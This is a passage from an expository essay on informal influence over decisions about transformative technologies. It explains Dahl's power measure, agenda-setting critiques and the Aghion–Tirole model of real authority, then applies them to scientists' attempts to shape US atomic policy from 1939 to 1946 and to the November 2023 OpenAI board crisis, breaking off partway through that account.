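# Informal influence on the course of transformative technologies

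## Formal authority, informal influence and legibility

Informal influence means changing a decision without having the authority to make it. A president who signs an order has that authority, and anyone can read the signature. The adviser who persuaded the president to sign does not, and perhaps nobody outside the room knows they spoke.

Informal influence exists wherever people govern or run firms. It matters especially with powerful new technologies, because the people with the right to decide about them often understand them poorly and have to rely on others who know more. In the 1940s, American physicists gave advice on the atomic bomb but had no right to decide on its use. Between 2023 and 2026, company employees, researchers, funders and the staff of small nonprofit organisations tried to affect the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.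 Some people with informal influence wanted to speed up that development and others wanted to restrain it.

*The Concept of Power*, a 1957 article by the political scientist Robert Dahl, uses a hypothetical company to show why the person who announces a decision may not be the one to study. Whenever the president of the XYZ Corporation announces a new policy, the top officials comply at once. An investigator then discovers that the head of the sales department had proposed every one of those policies to the president beforehand. Dahl thought that a record of who took which position, and when, would also clear up much of the mystery around Harry Hopkins and Sherman Adams, close aides to Presidents Roosevelt and Eisenhower.

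### The right to decide

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, held through an office, a law, a contract or a vote. The best-known account of why people recognise a right to command comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. His 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation* distinguishes three grounds. Traditional authority, such as that of a patriarch or hereditary prince, rests on custom. Charismatic authority rests on personal devotion to someone with an extraordinary gift, such as a prophet, a warlord or a great party leader. Legal authority rests on a belief in the validity of law and in the competence of the people who hold office under its rules. Modern civil servants, legislatures that pass statutes and company boards that dismiss chief executives all have legal authority.

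Weber distinguished these grounds from the motives that make people obey in practice, including fear, hope of reward and many kinds of interest. This distinction helps to identify informal influence. An official may do what a donor wants in the hope of a later favour without believing that the donor has a right to give orders. Prestige is a harder case because it resembles charisma. A minister who follows a famous physicist's advice out of admiration is still free to refuse it and knows this, so the physicist has influence but the minister keeps the authority. If the minister felt bound to obey, the physicist would have charismatic authority in Weber's sense, regardless of the physicist's legal position.

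### Dahl's measure

Dahl wanted a definition of power that a researcher could in principle calculate. His starting point was that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. If he stood on a street corner and commanded all drivers to keep to the right, they would keep to the right, and nobody would credit him with power over them. A policeman who turns the traffic off its usual course does have power. The difference lies in what the drivers would have done anyway, and Dahl wrote it as a subtraction:

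M = P(B does x, if A acts) − P(B does x, if A does not act)

M stands for *Macht*, German for power. Suppose a minister will approve a new testing rule with probability 0.9 if a scientist writes to her, and with probability 0.6 if the scientist stays silent. The scientist's power over that decision through the letter is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. An observer who knew only that the scientist wrote and the minister approved might credit the letter with the whole result, even though approval was likely without it.

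In Dahl's own example, the Senate votes for a tax increase with probability 0.4 if the President appeals for it on television and 0.1 if he does not, so M is again 0.3. The two cases differ in how often A's action was responsible for a success, assuming that the action never dissuades B. In ten cases like the minister's, the rule passes nine times and would have passed six times without the letter, so the letter made the difference in a third of the successes. In ten cases like the Senate's, the tax passes four times and would have passed once without the appeal, so the appeal made the difference in three-quarters of the successes. An adviser who backs proposals that were going to succeed anyway can therefore have a long record of successes with little effect on any of them.

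This arithmetic measures counterfactual influence, the difference between what was decided and what would have been decided had the actor not intervened. M expresses that difference as a change in probability, regardless of what the actor intended. It is zero when B's behaviour does not depend on A's, and it can be negative. Dahl's example is a father whose requests to mow the lawn reliably send his son off swimming. A pressure group whose support embarrasses a politician into voting the other way would also have a negative M.

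Dahl set two conditions that rule out many claims of influence before anyone has to estimate a probability. A's action must come before B's response, however short the interval, and some connection must exist between them. A memorandum fails the first condition if it reached the ministry after the minister had made up her mind, and the second if no one in the ministry received it.

The measure covers both formal authority and informal influence, and Dahl used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably. But one of his examples shows how much formal authority and informal influence can differ in effect. A professor would like a student, Jones, to read a certain book over the holidays. Jones has a 1 in 100 chance of reading it unprompted, and a polite request doesn't change that. If the professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in 100. The request has an M of zero and the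 threat an M of 0.98. Dahl called the resource that a person can exploit the base of their power, and the professor's base here is his formal right to give grades. People without such a right need another base, such as expertise, money, access or a reputation that others want to benefit from.

An M measured for one kind of decision does not apply to another. Dahl could almost always get ten students to take a Friday examination, while the New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He saw no valid way to say which of them had more power, because the responses were of different kinds and the groups were of different sizes. Published rankings of the most influential people in a field have the same problem. Dahl also admitted that his definition presupposes observations that may often be impossible to make. For example, nobody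 can observe the same minister on the same day both with and without the letter.

### Agendas and wants

Dahl's best-known application was a study of New Haven, *Who Governs?* (1961). For each of a series of decisions, he established who had initiated the winning option, who had vetoed other people's proposals and whose proposals had been rejected. He counted the people with the highest share of successes as the most influential. Because a study of this kind starts from actual decisions, it misses matters that never came up for decision.

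Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that power has a second face, in which a person can work to sustain values and rules of procedure that keep certain issues out of the public domain. When this works best, it leaves no decision for a researcher to examine. Influence over which questions and options reach the people who decide is called agenda setting. An adviser who draws up a list of three options for a minister may influence the outcome more than the colleague who argues for one of them at the meeting.

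Their sharpest example came from Dahl's own material on New Haven. The city's Citizens Action Commission, a body of prominent residents, neither initiated nor vetoed the mayor's proposals, and Dahl concluded that it had almost no power. He had also noticed that the mayor, Richard Lee, was good at estimating what the commission would accept. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the evidence might just as plausibly point to a commission so powerful that Lee proposed nothing it would fight. The record would be the same in either case. A mayor who anticipates an objection also does not fit Dahl's condition about timing, because he responds before the commission acts, and it may never act.

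The criticism is a stronger objection to counting successes than to the 1957 formula. Let x be "the committee votes on the proposal", and suppose the chance of a vote is 0.8 if a certain adviser does nothing and 0.1 if he speaks privately to the chair. M for the vote is then 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7, so the formula captures the agenda setting. The difficulty is finding out that the private conversation took place and knowing that the committee would otherwise have voted.

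A later critique, *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), objects that Bachrach and Baratz conflated covert control by somebody with a general bias in the way an institution works. The objection is serious for anyone who wants to know who changed a decision. A ministry may never discuss a subject because a lobbyist asked its officials not to, or because no unit in the ministry is responsible for it. The two cases look the same from outside, but only the first involves influence by an identifiable person.

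Dahl looked for conflicts between preferences that people openly express, and Bachrach and Baratz added grievances that never get a hearing. In *Power* (1974), the British theorist Steven Lukes argued that the powerful may also shape what people perceive and want, so that no grievance arises. He called this the third dimension of power. A scientist or an investor who spends ten years persuading officials that a technology is dangerous, or that a rival country will build it first, may not need to lobby when a decision comes up, because the officials already want what the persuader wants. A researcher who begins with the week of the decision will then find no influence, and one who studies the officials' opinions will find that the officials hold them sincerely.

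It is hard to show that such a conviction is the product of power. Lukes quoted an objection by Dahl's colleague Nelson Polsby that an analyst who claims to know a group's "real" interests can explain away any disagreement by the group as false consciousness, and so can never be proved wrong. Lukes kept the third dimension but later dropped part of his definition of power. In 1974 he had written that A exercises power over B by affecting B contrary to B's interests. He later thought this was a mistake, because people can also be powerful by advancing the interests of others, and because power is a capacity that its holder may never use.

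The correction makes Lukes's idea easier to apply to advisers. Lukes wrote about domination and the willing compliance of the dominated. An adviser usually has less formal power than the official whose mind he changes, and he may change it with a sound argument that serves the official well. Influence on what people want therefore includes honest teaching as well as manipulation. Whether the influence had an effect is a separate question from whether it was honest or manipulative.

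### Real authority: the Aghion–Tirole model

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how someone without the right to decide can end up deciding. It defines real authority as effective control over decisions, as distinct from the right to make them. In its example, shareholders have limited control over a board of directors, the top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. Aghion and Tirole took the central idea from Weber, who observed that officials can exert substantial control over a bureaucracy they do not own. In both accounts, real authority comes from the subordinate knowing more than the superior.

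The model has a superior, who holds the formal authority, and an agent, who looks into possible projects and recommends one. At most one project can go ahead. By investing effort the superior learns what each project would bring with probability E, and the agent learns it with probability e. There are then three possible courses of events:

- The superior knows the projects, with probability E, and picks the one she likes best.
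- The superior does not know them but the agent does, with probability (1 − E)e. He recommends his own favourite and she approves it.
- Neither knows them, with probability (1 − E)(1 − e), and no project goes ahead.

If the superior is informed with probability E = 0.2 and the agent with probability e = 0.7, she follows the agent's recommendation in 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of cases. She acts on her own knowledge in 0.2, and no project goes ahead in the remaining 0.24. She has full formal authority and could overrule the agent every time. When she is uninformed she doesn't, because some of the projects would be very bad for her and she cannot tell which.

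She will accept the agent's advice only if their interests overlap enough that his favourite project is, on average, no worse for her than inaction. Aghion and Tirole express this overlap as a number α between 0 and 1, the share of her maximum gain B that she can expect from his favourite project. If α = 0.5, a superior who accepts the advice expects 0.2B + 0.56 × 0.5B = 0.48B, before subtracting the cost of her own effort. If she ignores it, she expects 0.2B. If the agent's favourite projects would harm her on average, she would do better to reject them, and his expertise would give him no control.

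The two probabilities also depend on each other. A superior has less reason to investigate when her agent is diligent and shares her aims, and an agent has less reason to investigate when his superior is likely to know enough to overrule him. If E rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the agent works as hard as before, his recommendation decides only 28% of cases. In the model he works less, so the share is even lower.

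Anything that leaves the superior less time to learn moves control towards the agent. Aghion and Tirole discuss overload, where one person has formal authority over too many activities, and urgency, where a short deadline permits only a cursory check. Both are common in governments that have to respond to a fast-moving technology. A senator quoted in *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues, 2025) said that without the help of interest groups, it would be impossible to consider all the important nuances of so many issues. To check their advice, he asked each group who disagreed with it and why, and he discounted its view if a major objection later surfaced that the group had not mentioned. The study is preliminary, based on questionnaires from twelve decision makers, and cannot show how common such checks are.

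The model also predicts when an agent will withhold information from his superior. He gains from a better-informed superior only if β, the share of his own maximum benefit that he can expect if her favourite project goes ahead, is larger than e. With e = 0.7 and β = 0.5, for example, an adviser does better if his superior stays uninformed. Expert advisers who disagree with the people they advise therefore have a motive to make recommendations without explaining them.

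Real authority still differs from counterfactual influence, as the version of the model with two worthwhile projects shows. If the superior and the agent prefer the same project with probability 0.5, and E = 0.2 and e = 0.7, the agent's favourite goes ahead with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.56 = 0.66. Without an agent, the superior would have had more reason to look into the matter herself. If her E had risen to 0.4, the same project would have gone ahead with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Dahl's M for the agent is therefore 0.66 − 0.2 = 0.46. This is somewhat less than his real authority of 0.56, because part of his control replaced effort that she would otherwise have made.

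Aghion and Tirole's model has a single agent, hired by a superior in the same organisation. It fits a civil servant or a staff scientist better than a campaigner, a donor or the head of another company. Outsiders may bring threats or rewards as well as information, and there may be many of them giving conflicting advice.

### Legibility

Aghion and Tirole suggested measuring real authority in an organisation by using questionnaires, counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, and observing whom other people court. They warned that the count needs correcting because subordinates do not put forward projects that they expect to fail. The same difficulty arose in New Haven, with the roles reversed, because in both settings the evidence that would settle the matter consists largely of things that people decided not to do or say.

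The quality missing here is legibility, a term from the political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott. His *Seeing Like a State* (1998) described how governments made their populations legible. Permanent surnames, land registers, standard weights and measures, and censuses let officials in a capital know who lived where and owned what, so that they could tax and conscript people. Applying the term to power reverses Scott's use, because citizens, journalists and historians are now the ones observing, and they observe the people who affect decisions. Here, legibility means how easily an outsider can see who acted, by what means and to what effect.

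Part of Scott's argument about legibility also applies to records of decisions. He stressed that a register simplifies the life it describes, and that officials who mistook the register for the life did great damage. A list of votes is also a simplification. It names everyone who voted but not who persuaded them, so a reader who relies on it will see only formal authority.

Both formal authority and informal influence can be either visible or hidden, as four ordinary cases show.

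| | Easy for an outsider to see | Hard for an outsider to see |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal authority** | A public vote in a legislature | A classified decision by an authorised official |
| **Informal influence** | An open letter with named signatories | A private call to the person who decides |

An official who takes a classified decision has the authority to do so, and the law may require her to keep it secret. The signatories of an open letter have no authority to decide anything, but anyone can read their names, their demand and the date. It is therefore clear who acted and by what means, but usually unclear whether the letter changed anything. With a private call, all three can be unclear. A case's position in the table can also change over time, for example when an archive opens or one party to a call talks to a reporter.

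The columns differ from the familiar division between insider work, which seeks influence by privately advising the deciding institution or working in it, and outsider work, which seeks it through public pressure. In *The invisible side of AI governance*, Charbel-Raphael (2026) describes both from experience as a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety, much of whose work consists of private memos and letters to a single policymaker. He notes that insider work and invisible work usually go together, but not always. For example, when a campaign group briefs a member of parliament, this is close to insider work but still fairly visible.

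Low legibility leads people to both overstate and understate informal influence. People who made a private call can take credit for an outcome that would have happened anyway, or deny a part they did play, and few others can contradict them. Their opponents can also exaggerate their role. In May 2026, the signing of an American executive order was cancelled after private telephone calls, and accounts of the episode may overstate or understate the effect of those calls.

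## Scientists and the atomic bomb, 1939 to 1946

Scientists who had no authority over American atomic policy tried to change it four times between 1939 and 1946. In 1939 a few physicists asked President Franklin Roosevelt to support research on uranium. In 1941 British scientists and their American colleagues convinced Roosevelt's government that it could build an atomic bomb in time to use it in the war. In the summer of 1945 scientists on the bomb project opposed an attack on Japan without warning. That autumn many of them campaigned against a bill that they thought would put the army in charge of atomic energy. Archives have since opened, so readers can now trace many of the letters and reports from person to person, which few people could have done at the time.

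### The letter to Roosevelt

In December 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that uranium nuclei split roughly in half when neutrons strike them. This process, fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. An unchecked chain reaction could cause a huge explosion. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, feared that Germany would be the first to build a bomb that worked this way.

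Scientists' first approach to the American government achieved almost nothing. According to the physicist Henry Smyth's official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, George Pegram of Columbia University telephoned the Navy Department in March 1939 and arranged for its representatives to meet Enrico Fermi, who was working on chain reactions there. The Navy expressed interest and asked to be kept informed.

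Szilard next planned to warn Belgium. He and two other Hungarian physicists, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, wanted to keep Germany from getting uranium ore from the Belgian Congo, and they went to Albert Einstein because he knew the Queen of Belgium. Around the same time, Szilard spoke to Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt, and the plan grew to include a warning to the president (Library of Congress, 2020). Einstein and Szilard began work on the letter to Roosevelt on July 30, and it is dated August 2, 1939. In it, Einstein wrote that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable and urged Roosevelt to support research. Some accounts treat Szilard as the real author. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes the biographer Walter Isaacson, who thought that Einstein was deeply involved in writing and revising the letter and in deciding how to get it to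 Roosevelt.

Sachs did not see the president until October 11, after war had broken out in Europe. He wanted to present the letter in person so that it would reach Roosevelt "by way of the ear", as the Nuclear Museum quotes him. Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about finding the money. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), the Department of Energy's official history, a second conversation over breakfast the next morning convinced him.

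The result was an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, with one officer each from the Army and the Navy. It first met on October 21, and on November 1 it recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide. The Army and Navy provided the first money, $6,000, in February 1940.

In his recollections, *America 1938 through November 1940*, Szilard wrote that he and his colleagues had wanted official recognition, which would have helped them raise private funds, rather than federal money. He said the subject of money came up at the meeting through "a comedy of errors". The government spent the $6,000 slowly. By November 1940, according to Smyth's figures, about $3,200 had gone on graphite and cadmium.

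### Sachs as a broker

Szilard knew the physics but had no way to reach the president. Einstein had a name that Roosevelt would recognise, and Sachs could get an appointment. Sachs linked the émigré physicists and the White House, which otherwise had almost no contact, a position sociologists call brokerage. A broker can affect whether a message goes through, when it arrives and in what form. Sachs held Einstein's letter until he could deliver it himself, then read to Roosevelt from his own cover letter and summarised Einstein's main points. The physicists could not see what was happening at the White House and, as Gosling notes, interpreted the delay as a sign that Roosevelt did not take the danger seriously.

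A broker's advantage depends on being the only link. Suppose Sachs would get a warning through to Roosevelt with probability 0.9. If nobody else could do it, Dahl's measure M for Sachs is 0.9. If a second go-between would also try, with an independent 0.8 probability of success, Roosevelt would hear the warning with probability 0.98 if Sachs acted and 0.8 if he did not. M falls to 0.18, although Sachs does the same work.

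In 1939 Sachs was almost the physicists' only link to the government. Pegram's telephone call had opened another, but only to the Navy. This changed in June 1940, when the engineer Vannevar Bush, president of the Carnegie Institution in Washington, persuaded Roosevelt to set up a National Defense Research Committee under his leadership. Bush had first won over Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser, and the meeting with the president took less than ten minutes. The new body took over the Uranium Committee. For security reasons, Bush barred foreign-born scientists from membership, so Szilard and his friends now depended on American colleagues to consult them. Wigner and Teller continued to advise in this way. Sachs still wrote to the White House in 1940 to ask for more support and better organisation, but Roosevelt now had an official whose job was to bring him scientific advice.

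### The MAUD report and Bush's access to Roosevelt

In June 1941 Roosevelt gave Bush a stronger post as director of the new Office of Scientific Research and Development, which reported directly to the president. The office had authority to direct research, but only Roosevelt could decide to build a bomb. Bush was not yet convinced that a bomb was worth the effort. He had asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the uranium work, and its committee, under the physicist Arthur Compton, reported in May that a bomb was unlikely before 1945. A second report in July gave no assurance of immediate applications.

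Bush got the evidence he lacked from Britain. Two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had done theoretical work on a bomb made from uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most easily. In spring 1940 the British government set up a committee, codenamed MAUD, to study the idea. It estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would produce an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb and that it could be ready in about two years. Bush and his close colleague James Conant, the president of Harvard, received a draft of the committee's report in July 1941 through their liaison office in London. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* attributes the British report's effect to its concrete plans and to the high standing of the British scientists with Bush, Conant and Roosevelt.

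Mark Oliphant, a physicist who knew the British work well, flew to the United States in August. He discovered that Briggs, who was also a broker, had put the British reports in his safe without showing them to his committee. The Nuclear Museum's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* recounts the episode partly in Oliphant's own words. Oliphant went around Briggs and described the British findings to Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron, at Berkeley. In September, Lawrence and Compton discussed the matter with Conant in Chicago. They suggested a third Academy review, and several people told Bush that the work should go faster.

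Oliphant probably increased the pressure on Bush and perhaps brought the decision forward by some weeks, but his part in it was limited. Bush had the draft of the British report before Oliphant arrived and could have taken it to Roosevelt without him. Lawrence had been complaining since early 1941 that Briggs was too slow. In Smyth's account, Oliphant's visit prompted one of many informal discussions.

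Bush met with Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace on October 9, 1941, without waiting for the third Academy review. He summarised the British findings, discussed cost and duration, and emphasised how uncertain the predictions were. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt wanted fast progress but limited the work to research and development. Bush had to establish whether a bomb was feasible and what it would cost, and he needed further permission to start production. Roosevelt also confined discussion of policy to himself, Wallace, the Secretary of War, the Army's Chief of Staff, Bush and Conant. No nuclear physicist belonged to this group, so the men who had raised the alarm were now excluded from official discussions of what to do with the weapon.

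Compton's third report, on November 6, was more cautious than the British one but also concluded that a bomb was feasible. He put the cost of separating enough uranium-235 at between $50 million and $100 million. Bush forwarded the report to the president on November 27. According to Smyth, Conant, speaking for Bush, announced an "all out" effort on December 6, the day before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. Roosevelt returned the report on January 19, 1942, with a handwritten "OK". By then Bush had already chosen the people who would run the programme. Bush had something close to what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, since Roosevelt kept the right to refuse but approved a course that a better-informed subordinate had prepared.

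### Whether the letter or the British report mattered more

DocsTeach, the National Archives' teaching site, describes the *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt* as "credited with launching" what became the Manhattan Project. Einstein seems to have agreed. He later said he would not have lifted a finger if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb.

The spending is evidence against this view. By November 1941, two years after the committee's first meeting, the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000, while the budget for a single radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had reached several million dollars. The large increase in uranium funding came only after the MAUD report had persuaded Bush, and Bush had persuaded Roosevelt.

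Even so, Einstein's letter may have helped in ways that the budget does not show. The committee supported Fermi's and Szilard's work on graphite at Columbia, and by 1941 the president had known about uranium for two years. But Bush's new organisation might well have taken up uranium in 1940 without the letter, because American journals had been full of fission research and reports had reached Washington that part of a Berlin institute was working on it. The British committee's work did not depend on Einstein either.

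The letter may even have delayed the bomb. It led to a slow committee whose chairman kept the British findings in a safe, and its existence may have made a more vigorous body seem unnecessary. Szilard (1944) came close to this view in *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, where he wrote that the United States had been far ahead of other countries in October 1939 and had presumably lost its lead since then. He blamed administrators' attitude towards scientists. He was hardly impartial, as Bush's rules had kept him off the committee, and nobody can say how fast the work would have gone without a committee.

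The British report is therefore more likely to have changed the decision of October 1941, probably by bringing it forward. Without the report, somebody would very likely have proposed a bomb project once the United States was at war with Germany. But the first test took place on July 16, 1945, three weeks before the attack on Hiroshima, so a start several months later could have left President Harry Truman without a bomb that summer.

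### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

Germany's surrender in May 1945 ended the danger that had motivated Szilard in 1939. By then the question was how the United States would use the bomb against Japan. Truman had the authority to decide. The Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, consulted the Interim Committee, a group of officials and scientific administrators. Its Scientific Panel consisted of Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos.

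At a lunch on May 31, the group discussed Lawrence's idea that a demonstration of the bomb might persuade Japan to surrender. They rejected it because the bomb might fail, the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and the weapon would lose its shock value. On June 6 Stimson told Truman that the committee recommended an attack as soon as possible and without warning.

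Compton, who ran the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, had briefed his staff on June 2. Seven of them, including Szilard, then formed a committee under James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, and finished their report on June 11. In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) asked the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited area before any military use, and to seek international control of atomic weapons. They reasoned that the United States could keep its monopoly for only a few years because foreign scientists knew the basic facts, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make an agreement harder to reach. They stated that they did not presume to speak with authority on national policy, but were writing because they were among the few people who knew of the danger.

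Franck took the report to Washington on June 12. One of Stimson's aides told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, and Franck left it with an assistant. According to the Nuclear Museum, Compton attached a note objecting that the report ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. He also argued that the world would have no adequate warning of a future war if nobody used the bomb in this one. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever read the report.

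Officials were partly hiding an unwelcome argument, but the Scientific Panel did consider Franck's proposal. It concluded that no technical demonstration would make Japan surrender, and on June 21 the Interim Committee sided with the panel. Ralph Bard, a committee member and the Under Secretary of the Navy, afterwards wrote a memorandum in favour of a warning, without success. Expertise had given the physicists influence in 1941, when the British and American reviews agreed. In June 1945 Stimson could choose between two groups of experts, and the group with official standing supported what the committee had already recommended.

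Szilard then appealed to Truman directly. His first petition, dated July 3, asked the president to rule out the use of atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war", and 59 people in Chicago signed it. Szilard sent copies to the laboratories at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos with a covering letter, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, in which he pointed out that people blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi acts. He never submitted this first version, and rewrote it to win broader support. The narrower version of July 17, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh his moral responsibilities. Szilard and 69 others signed it.

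Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who passed it to Kenneth Nichols, an army officer on the project. Nichols passed it to General Leslie Groves, the project's military head. Groves disliked Szilard and thought such interference endangered secrecy. He did not send it to Stimson's office until August, after the order to bomb had gone out on July 25. Stimson's assistant filed the petition as secret, and according to the Nuclear Museum neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it.

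Groves controlled the petition's delivery, as Sachs had controlled the letter's, and he kept it from Truman. This may not have changed the outcome. The Interim Committee had already heard the case for a demonstration and rejected it. The request for published terms had better prospects, because officials were still arguing about the terms in July, and Stimson wanted to offer Japan some assurance about the emperor. On July 26 Truman joined a public call for Japan's surrender that left the emperor's position unclear. If Truman had read the petition, he could have replied that he had met its main condition, since he had published terms and Japan had not accepted them.

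### The campaign against the May–Johnson bill

After Hiroshima, Congress had to decide who would control atomic energy in peacetime. The War Department drafted a bill, and Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it in October 1945. Many scientists feared that it would leave the military in control of research. They also objected to its penalties of up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine for security breaches. Bush, Conant and Groves testified for the bill at a hearing of May's committee on October 9.

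The existence of the bomb was no longer secret, so the scientists could take their case to the public. They wrote to and visited members of Congress and talked to newspapers. The Nuclear Museum says a group in Chicago enlisted a law professor, Edward Levi, to criticise the bill. TIME, in *The Atomic Age*, mocked the scientists as "the world's guilty men" and reported that some talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown. It also reported that the House committee had received many protests and had begun to revise the bill. In November, scientists from several sites founded what became the Federation of American Scientists. The scientists had public prestige because they had built the bomb, and unlike Szilard in July, they did not need Groves to deliver their message.

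Truman withdrew his support as opposition grew. In the Senate, Brien McMahon of Connecticut obtained a special committee on atomic energy, which he chaired, and on December 20 he introduced his own bill. Groves opposed it because he found its security provisions weak and wanted the military to keep custody of atomic weapons. The Senate passed the bill on June 1, 1946, the House passed a version by 265 votes to 79 on July 20, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1.

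The Act gave the scientists the civilian control they had wanted, under a five-member Atomic Energy Commission whom the president appointed with the advice of the Senate. But it did not restore the free exchange of research that many of them had also wanted. The FBI had to investigate anyone who needed access to the commission's restricted information, and the Act stopped the transfer of atomic technology to other countries, including Britain, whose scientists had supplied the MAUD report. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, by The President and the Bomb, points out that McMahon's first draft had been much closer to the scientists' views. While the Senate was considering it, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and secrecy became much harder to oppose.

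The federation (FAS), in *Our History*, calls itself "instrumental" in the passage of the Act. It is an interested party, but the claim is plausible, since the House committee began to change its bill during the protests. The bill also had other opponents. Several legislators disliked the military's role, and McMahon had his own reasons to want a committee and a bill with his name on it. The scientists may have supplied arguments and public pressure to politicians who were already inclined to use them. The standard history, by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, rests on classified files. But the Atomic Energy Commission owed its existence to the outcome of this dispute, and The President and the Bomb, in *Hewlett and Anderson 1962*, cautions that the commission's officials could modify the history.

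### What separated success from failure

The table treats civilian control and secrecy as separate aims, because the scientists won the first and lost the second.

| Attempt | Was the decision open? | Sponsor in office | Did officials want something similar? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, 1939 | Yes | None; Sachs was an unofficial adviser | Partly; Roosevelt feared a German bomb but worried about money | A committee and $6,000 |
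| MAUD report, 1941 | Yes | Bush | Yes, if a bomb could be ready in time | A much larger programme |
| Franck Report, June 1945 | Formally, but Truman already had a recommendation | Only Bard, and late | No | Rejected |
| Petition, July 1945 | Barely | None | Only on publishing surrender terms | Never reached Truman |
| Civilian control, 1945–46 | Yes | McMahon | Many legislators did | Won |
| Less secrecy, 1945–46 | Yes | McMahon, at first | No | Lost |

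The table cannot show which condition mattered most, because the conditions tend to occur together. Nearly all of them favoured the scientists in 1941 and nearly all were against them in July 1945. The two aims of the last campaign make a better comparison, because the same people pursued both in the same months and with the same senator. They won on civilian control, where many legislators already agreed with them, and lost on secrecy, where most did not.

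Having a sponsor was not enough either. Bush had at least as much prestige in October 1945 as in October 1941, but the May–Johnson bill failed despite his support. In 1941 he had needed to convince only President Roosevelt, in a closed meeting. Access to the president mattered less in 1945, because hundreds of legislators had a vote and Bush's opponents could speak in public.

Advice was also easier to accept before officials had committed themselves to a plan, which could happen well before the formal decision. Truman could have changed his mind until the last days before Hiroshima, but his advisers had been working towards using the bomb for months, and a demonstration would have required them to abandon a plan they had already agreed. In 1939, by contrast, Roosevelt could satisfy Sachs with a committee and a small sum of money, without giving up anything his officials wanted.

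## Employees who overruled a board and employees who asked for a slower pace

In November 2023 almost the whole staff of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Szilard and the others who signed his petition in July 1945 had made no such threat. Altman returned five days later, although the board had the right to dismiss him and the employees had no right to reinstate him. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of several AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a public statement that asked the American government to help develop the means to slow AI development, but they did not threaten to leave.

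### The board's right to dismiss Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human cognitive abilities, benefits all humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit company to raise capital, and Microsoft became the largest investor, but the nonprofit's board still governed the whole organisation. In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were independent directors and held no shares. Any four of the six could dismiss the chief executive.

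Much of the evidence about what they did comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued in 2024, claiming that its leaders had abandoned the nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The claims concerned promises to a charity, so the verdict does not settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that a board may fire a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

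Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year. In sworn testimony from October 2025, which a reader posted online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Removal became feasible after several directors left in quick succession for unrelated reasons. When the independent directors asked him for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it in a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

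### From the dismissal to the reinstatement

On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The directors had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side or consulted Microsoft or any other investor, according to Elizabeth Lopatto's courtroom reports (2026). *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reconstructs the following days from text messages and testimony.

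OpenAI (2023) announced Altman's dismissal on Friday. Its statement said that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no example. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee. He quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

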